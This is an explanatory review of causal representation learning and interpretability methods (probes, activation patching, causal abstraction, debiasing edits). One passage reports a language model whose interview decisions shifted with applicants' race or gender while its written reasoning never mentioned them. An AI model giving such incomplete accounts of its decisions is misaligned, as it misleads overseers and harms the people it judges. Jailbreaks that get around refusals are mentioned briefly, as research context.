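Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data. The standard score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, they pair each true variable with a learned one so that the correlations, ignoring sign, are as strong as possible, then take the average. A perfect score is 1. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports about 0.95 for its own method on synthetic data.

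Scores are much lower on data not designed to suit the method. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used physics simulators and graphics software to make realistic images and videos with known causal variables. The table shows average results for three kinds of image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. R² is the share of the variation in the true variables that a separate model can predict from all the learned variables together.

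| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true variables, for comparison | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Changes between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiple views | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

A high R² with a low MCC suggests that the network has captured the information but mixed the variables together. For example, rotating two independent variables by 45 degrees gives an R² of 1 and an MCC of 0.71. On videos, none of the five methods tested had an MCC much above 0.25.

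The comparison is harsh because the data did not meet the methods' assumptions. The method based on changes needs at least 2n + 1 environments for n changing variables, but the images came from only four camera views. Its MCC rose clearly when Chen and colleagues generated a new set with enough views. The multiple-view and contrastive methods were designed to recover groups of variables, so their low MCC is unsurprising. But someone with real data seldom knows whether the assumptions hold, and the results can be much worse when they don't. In another test, wrong environment labels reduced the R² of the method based on changes to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

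Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, found that the training task also matters. They kept the causal assumptions fixed and replaced reconstructing the input with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise which pieces of data belong together. MCC rose from 0.48 to 0.62 on the ball images and from 0.25 to 0.36 on videos of a robot. When the network had to fill in hidden parts of the input instead, MCC was lower, at 0.38 and 0.08. Li and colleagues also point out that a network can predict the next frame of a video well without learning the right variables. In a video of a person moving, the position of one joint constrains the position of another within the same frame, so a network can predict the picture from a mixture of the two positions.

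### A test with real light

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a real optical experiment instead of simulated images. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shines through two rotating polarisers, which dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them. A camera and several sensors record the result. The three colour intensities and two polariser angles are the true latent variables. An ordinary network trained on their known values could recover them from the images, so the images contained enough information to identify them.

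The researchers tested three methods, each from a different approach. They chose the settings to satisfy each method's assumptions about the latent variables, so only the optics and the sensors could violate those assumptions. None of the three methods consistently recovered the settings.

The method that used interventions had an MCC of 0.89 on simulated pictures of the same experiment but 0.29 on the real ones. On the real pictures, it also produced very different graphs each time it ran. The simulation had no noise, which is probably why the method worked there. The method that used paired views recovered the colours but not the angles, even when one of the views was an almost perfect measurement of the angle. The time-based method did badly on both real and simulated data, so noise alone can't explain its failure. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that other network designs would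 have worked better.

A method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones. Success would have been less informative, since the researchers controlled how the latent variables affected one another.

### Scores that mislead

The scores themselves are not always reliable, and the lamp example shows one way MCC can go wrong. Suppose a method returns the two pixels unchanged, 2Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ + 2Z₂, as its learned variables. If the lamps are independent and vary equally, its MCC is 2/√5, or 0.89. If the lamps instead have a correlation of 0.9, its MCC rises to 0.99, although the pixels still mix the lamps in the same proportions.

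Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the standard scores on artificial representations whose quality they knew. When the true variables were correlated, representations that mixed them together had MCCs of up to 0.97. This is a serious flaw in a test of causal methods, because variables that cause one another are usually correlated.

Pure noise can also get a high MCC, for the same reason that a long search produces chance findings. With half as many learned variables as samples, random numbers scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of learned variables reaches about a tenth of the number of samples, as it often does in studies of language models' internal features. They recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside the real one. R² passed this test, but it doesn't distinguish separate variables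 from mixed ones.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. If a method learns Z³ instead of a Gaussian variable Z, only the scale has changed, which most theorems allow, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.77. This might explain part of the shortfall in CausalVerse, but it could hardly explain scores of 0.25.

In some cases, it isn't clear how many variables a method should find. Joshi and colleagues describe a circuit in which temperature determines a resistor's resistance, while current and resistance together determine the voltage. There are four quantities, but temperature and current determine the other two. A representation with only those two loses no information, yet the standard scores can't reliably distinguish it from one that omits something important. Two variables may be enough to predict the circuit's state, but someone who plans to replace the resistor also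 needs the resistance. Schölkopf and colleagues likewise say that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible.

### Has it helped in practice?

When people supply the variables, knowing which ones cause which can make a representation more useful. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, created a task with two yes-or-no variables, A and B, where A normally determines B. They trained a network to predict both from 39,600 ordinary examples and 400 in which they had set B at random. The network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data, but 58.56% when B was set at random, because it had relied on signs of B, which are easier to detect, to predict A.

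To fix this, they require the network's representations of A and B to be independent in the examples where someone has set B. They report that this made models more robust than ordinary training did, including on photographs of faces and on toxic comments. But they already knew what the variables were and which one caused the other, and had labels for both, so the method didn't have to discover any of this.

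Evidence that discovering unknown causal variables helps in practice is much weaker. Locatello and colleagues found no sign that better-separated variables reduced the data needed for later tasks. Gamella and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real-world applications were still lacking, and newer work has not clearly changed this. The method that scored 0.95 on synthetic data was also used to forecast from real data, but there nobody could check whether it had found the right variables. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) applies causal representation learning to predicting how cells respond to interventions, but uses computer-generated images of objects to test whether its method recovers the true variables.

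Better predictions in such studies could come from the causal variables or from a network that happens to suit the data. Biologists could help distinguish these explanations by intervening on cells in a way not found in the training data. If the learned variables are causal, a model that uses them should predict the result better than an equally large network trained on the same data without the causal assumptions.

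## How can we tell which internal features a trained model uses?

Even if a network has learned the right variables, its answers may depend on something else. Changing a feature of the input can show whether the answer depends on that feature, but not where the network stores the information or how to remove it.

Asking a model which features it uses is unreliable, because its explanation can omit features that affect its decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the researchers changed only the signals of the applicant's race or gender. Its written reasoning about those CVs never mentioned race or gender.

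Researchers therefore study a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. They need to know whether the activations contain information about a feature and whether the output depends on that information.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from a network's activations. Suppose the cow and camel classifier is a network with two internal units, one for shape (cow +1, camel −1) and one for background (grass +1, sand −1), and again answers "cow" if its score is positive. Here are two possible final layers:

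| Final score | Accuracy of a probe for the background | Does the answer depend on the background unit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × shape unit | 100% | No |
| 2 × background unit | 100% | Yes, entirely |

The two networks have identical activations in these units, so no probe trained on them can tell the networks apart.

A probe can succeed even if the network has no background unit. If 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, a probe can predict the background from the shape unit with 95% accuracy. On photographs where animal and background are unrelated, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

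Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different combinations of activations. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show which combination the network uses, if it uses any of them.

### Interventions on activations

To test whether the output depends on a component, researchers change its value while the network is running:

1. They run the network on an input and record the output.
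2. They run it again on the same input, but set the component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, before later layers can use it.
3. They compare the two outputs.

This removes the component. To replace its value instead, researchers run the network on another input, record the component's value, and insert that value in step 2.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure the effect of replacing an activation a with a value a′ from another input as

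effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x),

where x is the original input and m is a number that summarises the output. In one example, x is "The teacher", the other input is "The teachers", and m is log P("are") − log P("is"). If replacing an activation raises m a lot, that activation helps the model choose a verb that agrees with the noun.

The result depends on both the edit and the input. Suppose the animal network's score is 2 × shape + background. A clearly visible cow on grass scores 3. Removing the background lowers the score to 2, and replacing the background with the value for sand lowers the score to 1, so the answer is still "cow" in both cases. A half-hidden cow on grass, with a shape value of 0.2, scores 1.4. Removing the background lowers the score to 0.4, and the answer is still "cow", but replacing the background with the value for sand lowers the score to −0.6, and the answer becomes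 "camel".

Large models have too many components to test one at a time, so researchers often estimate each component's effect by multiplying the slope of m at the current activation by the change, a′ − a. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components, but the estimate can be badly wrong if m doesn't change linearly between a and a′. Marks and colleagues reduced this error by using slopes at ten points between the two values.

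### Causal abstraction

Knowing that a component matters doesn't tell us what it computes. Causal abstraction is a more ambitious claim, that a simple causal model and the network respond alike to matching interventions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, illustrate it with a small language model, GPT-2 small, which they trained to work out

y = (A and B) or C,

where A, B and C are true-or-false facts about the input. One hypothesis is that the network computes D = (A and B), stores it somewhere, and later combines it with C. Researchers can test this with an interchange intervention on two inputs, a base and a source:

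1. In the simple model, they calculate D for the source and insert it into the calculation for the base.
2. In the network, they record the activations at the supposed location of D for the source, and insert them while the network processes the base.
3. They check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose A, B and C are all false in the base, while A and B are true and C is false in the source. If the network uses the original formula, inserting the source's value of D into the base makes y true. If it instead uses the equivalent formula y = (A or C) and (B or C), and the location holds "A or C", inserting the source's value leaves y false, because "B or C" is still false in the base. The intervention therefore distinguishes two formulas that agree on every ordinary input. Li and colleagues found that the network used the original formula.

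The usual score is the share of input pairs on which the simple model and the network agree. A wrong hypothesis can score well. Li and colleagues first supposed that one location held the final answer, y, and this hypothesis scored about 78%, but the location held only C. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, a location that holds only C should score about 81% when tested for y, and an edit that does nothing should score about 53%. The mistake is easy to miss because y equals C unless A and B are both true.

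### Removing gender from a classifier of occupations

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used interventions to remove a spurious feature, gender, from a classifier that predicted occupation. The training data were biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. Retraining methods that give exceptions more weight would not have helped, because the training data contained no exceptions. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

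Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to decide which ones to remove. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

activations = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + error.

Here vᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, fᵢ is the feature's strength on the current input (usually zero), and b is a constant. People found these features much easier to interpret than neurons, although the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

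The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. Of these features, 67 had large effects. After looking at the text that activated each one most strongly, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to occupation, including some that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They called the method SHIFT.

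| Classifier | Correct occupation | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column counts "professor" for a man and "nurse" for a woman as matches, so 50% is ideal. The original figures imply that the classifier classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses correctly, but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses.

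Removing 55 random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were removed. When the researchers instead used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, removing those gave the same accuracy as removing the features chosen by human judgement, 88.5%.

However, the task was easier than it looks. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that 10 of the 55 features came from just after the layer that converts words into numbers. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training a new classifier on an earlier layer, gave 93.7% and 89.2%. The post fairly concludes that a harder test is needed to show what SHIFT adds,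 and that these results don't make it a bad method.

### Later attempts

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the occupation task with larger models. They chose features by regression on recorded activations, without intervening on the model, and then removed those that a person judged to be related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, which has about nine billion parameters, their method took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, excluding the time spent interpreting features. After retraining, accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 96.0% for SHIFT.

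Associations were therefore a good way to find candidate features in this task, but removing the features showed that the classifier relied on them. Recorded activations can also be misleading. In a separate study of grammar in GPT-2 small, the regression linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of words often appeared in the same sentences.

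Features can be chosen by correlation or by their estimated contribution to the model's output, and neither method is always better. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to remove demographic stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at recognising demographic groups. Choosing features by estimated contribution worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

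Karvonen and Marks tested a different kind of edit in their hiring experiments. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple prompts, but adding realistic details, such as a description of the company, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The gaps favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The researchers calculated the difference between a model's average activations for two groups and rescaled it to get a direction u of length 1. At every layer, they then moved each activation vector v to the midpoint between the groups along this direction:

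v′ = v − (v·u − c)u,

where v·u is the vector's position along the direction and c is the midpoint. In the four open models they edited, the gaps fell to below 2.5 points and usually below 1.

With names removed, the models still favoured applicants who listed a historically Black college. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so changing the college on a CV cannot show which difference matters. The same edit, neutralising the race direction that the researchers had found using other data, greatly reduced this preference, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race.

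### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match each claim about a network to one of Pearl's three levels. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. People try to get around these refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
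| Observation: activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Intervention: replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

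The two animal networks show that the distinction between observation and intervention is sound. Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is more debatable. Nobody can go back and give a patient a different drug, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change one activation. That seems to answer the simplest counterfactual questions directly.

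Counterfactuals about human concepts are much harder to check. To say that a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, researchers have to decide which activations count as recognising harm and which others should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues leave open when replacing activations answers a counterfactual question.

They also used language models to rate the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers, and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supported. This figure depends on how one reads common words such as "encodes", which the ratings treated as a counterfactual claim but researchers often use to mean only that a probe can find the information. The figure falls to 47% if one doesn't count claims that seemed too strong only because of such conventional wording. Both figures measure how papers describe their findings, not how many of the findings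 are wrong.

### Several explanations can fit one network

The results of an intervention can fit more than one explanation. Suppose a network has two units that both detect grass, and it answers "cow" if either is on. Given a photograph of sand, switching on one unit changes the answer to "cow". Switching off the same unit for a photograph of grass doesn't change the answer, because the other unit is still on. Someone might call the unit the network's grass detector after trying only the first edit, or think the network doesn't use it after trying only the second.

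Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions and calling a successful result "a" mechanism unless there is evidence against the alternatives. This answers the objection well, but it weakens the claims and doesn't find the missing mechanisms.

The features may not be unique either. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which data and assumptions determine them, but sometimes the data and assumptions determine only groups of features. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) examines when such groups keep their causal meaning. It starts from a causal abstraction in which each group, or block, stands for one concept. It proves that a reversible change of features preserves every such abstraction if the change recodes each block separately and then at most reorders the features, keeping track of which concept each belongs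 to. Any other reversible change breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

Their simplest counterexample has two yes-or-no features. X₁ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and X₂ is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. Suppose we keep X₂ but replace X₁ with Y₁, which is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 if they match. No information is lost, but no fixed value of Y₁ means "camel", so changing the animal to a camel now requires setting Y₁ to 1 on grass and 0 on sand.

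Two researchers can therefore find different features within a block and still agree about the effect of setting the whole block. But the theorem assumes they already know the blocks and the concepts, and that the abstraction is exact. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem by transferring edits between small networks trained on artificial data. The edits worked in all four networks tested, but the researchers had excluded another six that reconstructed the data poorly. The theorem shows which differences between descriptions are harmless, but not how to find the right blocks in a language model.

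### Edits that create unnatural activations

An intervention can also make a network appear to use an activation whose normal variation doesn't affect its output. Suppose an activation is always between 4 and 6, and the network gives the same answer for every value in that range but a different one at 0. Setting the activation to zero would change the answer, while replacing it with its value from another input would correctly show no effect.

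This problem occurs in practice. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender directions to zero, Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint worked much better, but still lowered the 12-billion-parameter version's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 73.2% to 69.5%. Mistral Small 24B's score fell by only 0.1 points.

Retraining the classifier after an edit can show whether the edit destroyed useful information. In Yin and colleagues' tests of SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 72.8% after the features were removed to 94.2% after the classifier was retrained. The information about occupation was still there, but the old classifier could not use it properly.

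Replacement values aren't always safe, because a value that is normal for one input may form an impossible combination with another input's activations. Joshi and colleagues' framework limits the claim by requiring researchers to state exactly which intervention they made, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether that intervention was realistic.

### Results beyond the tested prompts

An explanation can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and asked who had filled the cup. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the answer there. Only 24% of input pairs passed the interchange test in both directions. But for questions about the first three statements or the last one, the hypothesis matched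 the model's behavior about 90% of the time.

An explanation can also seem better than it is when researchers look for subsets where it works. In another experiment, the researchers tested a set of directions that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Agreement was 14.3% overall, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so an edit that did nothing would also pass that test.

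Interventions vary in how well they carry over to new prompts. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using short artificial scenarios, and the edits still worked on real CVs. They note that a 2025 attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan to remove racial bias roughly halved it but generalised poorly between prompt templates. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right that an intervention supports a claim only about the tested conditions, unless there are further reasons to expect it to generalise.

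Neel Nanda and co-authors argue that researchers should be more pragmatic and judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail in the cases that matter. How important it is to rule these out depends on the application. Someone removing gender from an occupation classifier can check the result on balanced biographies like those it will classify, so they don't need a unique explanation of the network. But there is no such test set for jailbreaks that nobody has written yet, so someone who wants a model to refuse them needs a reason to think that the same mechanism will be at work.
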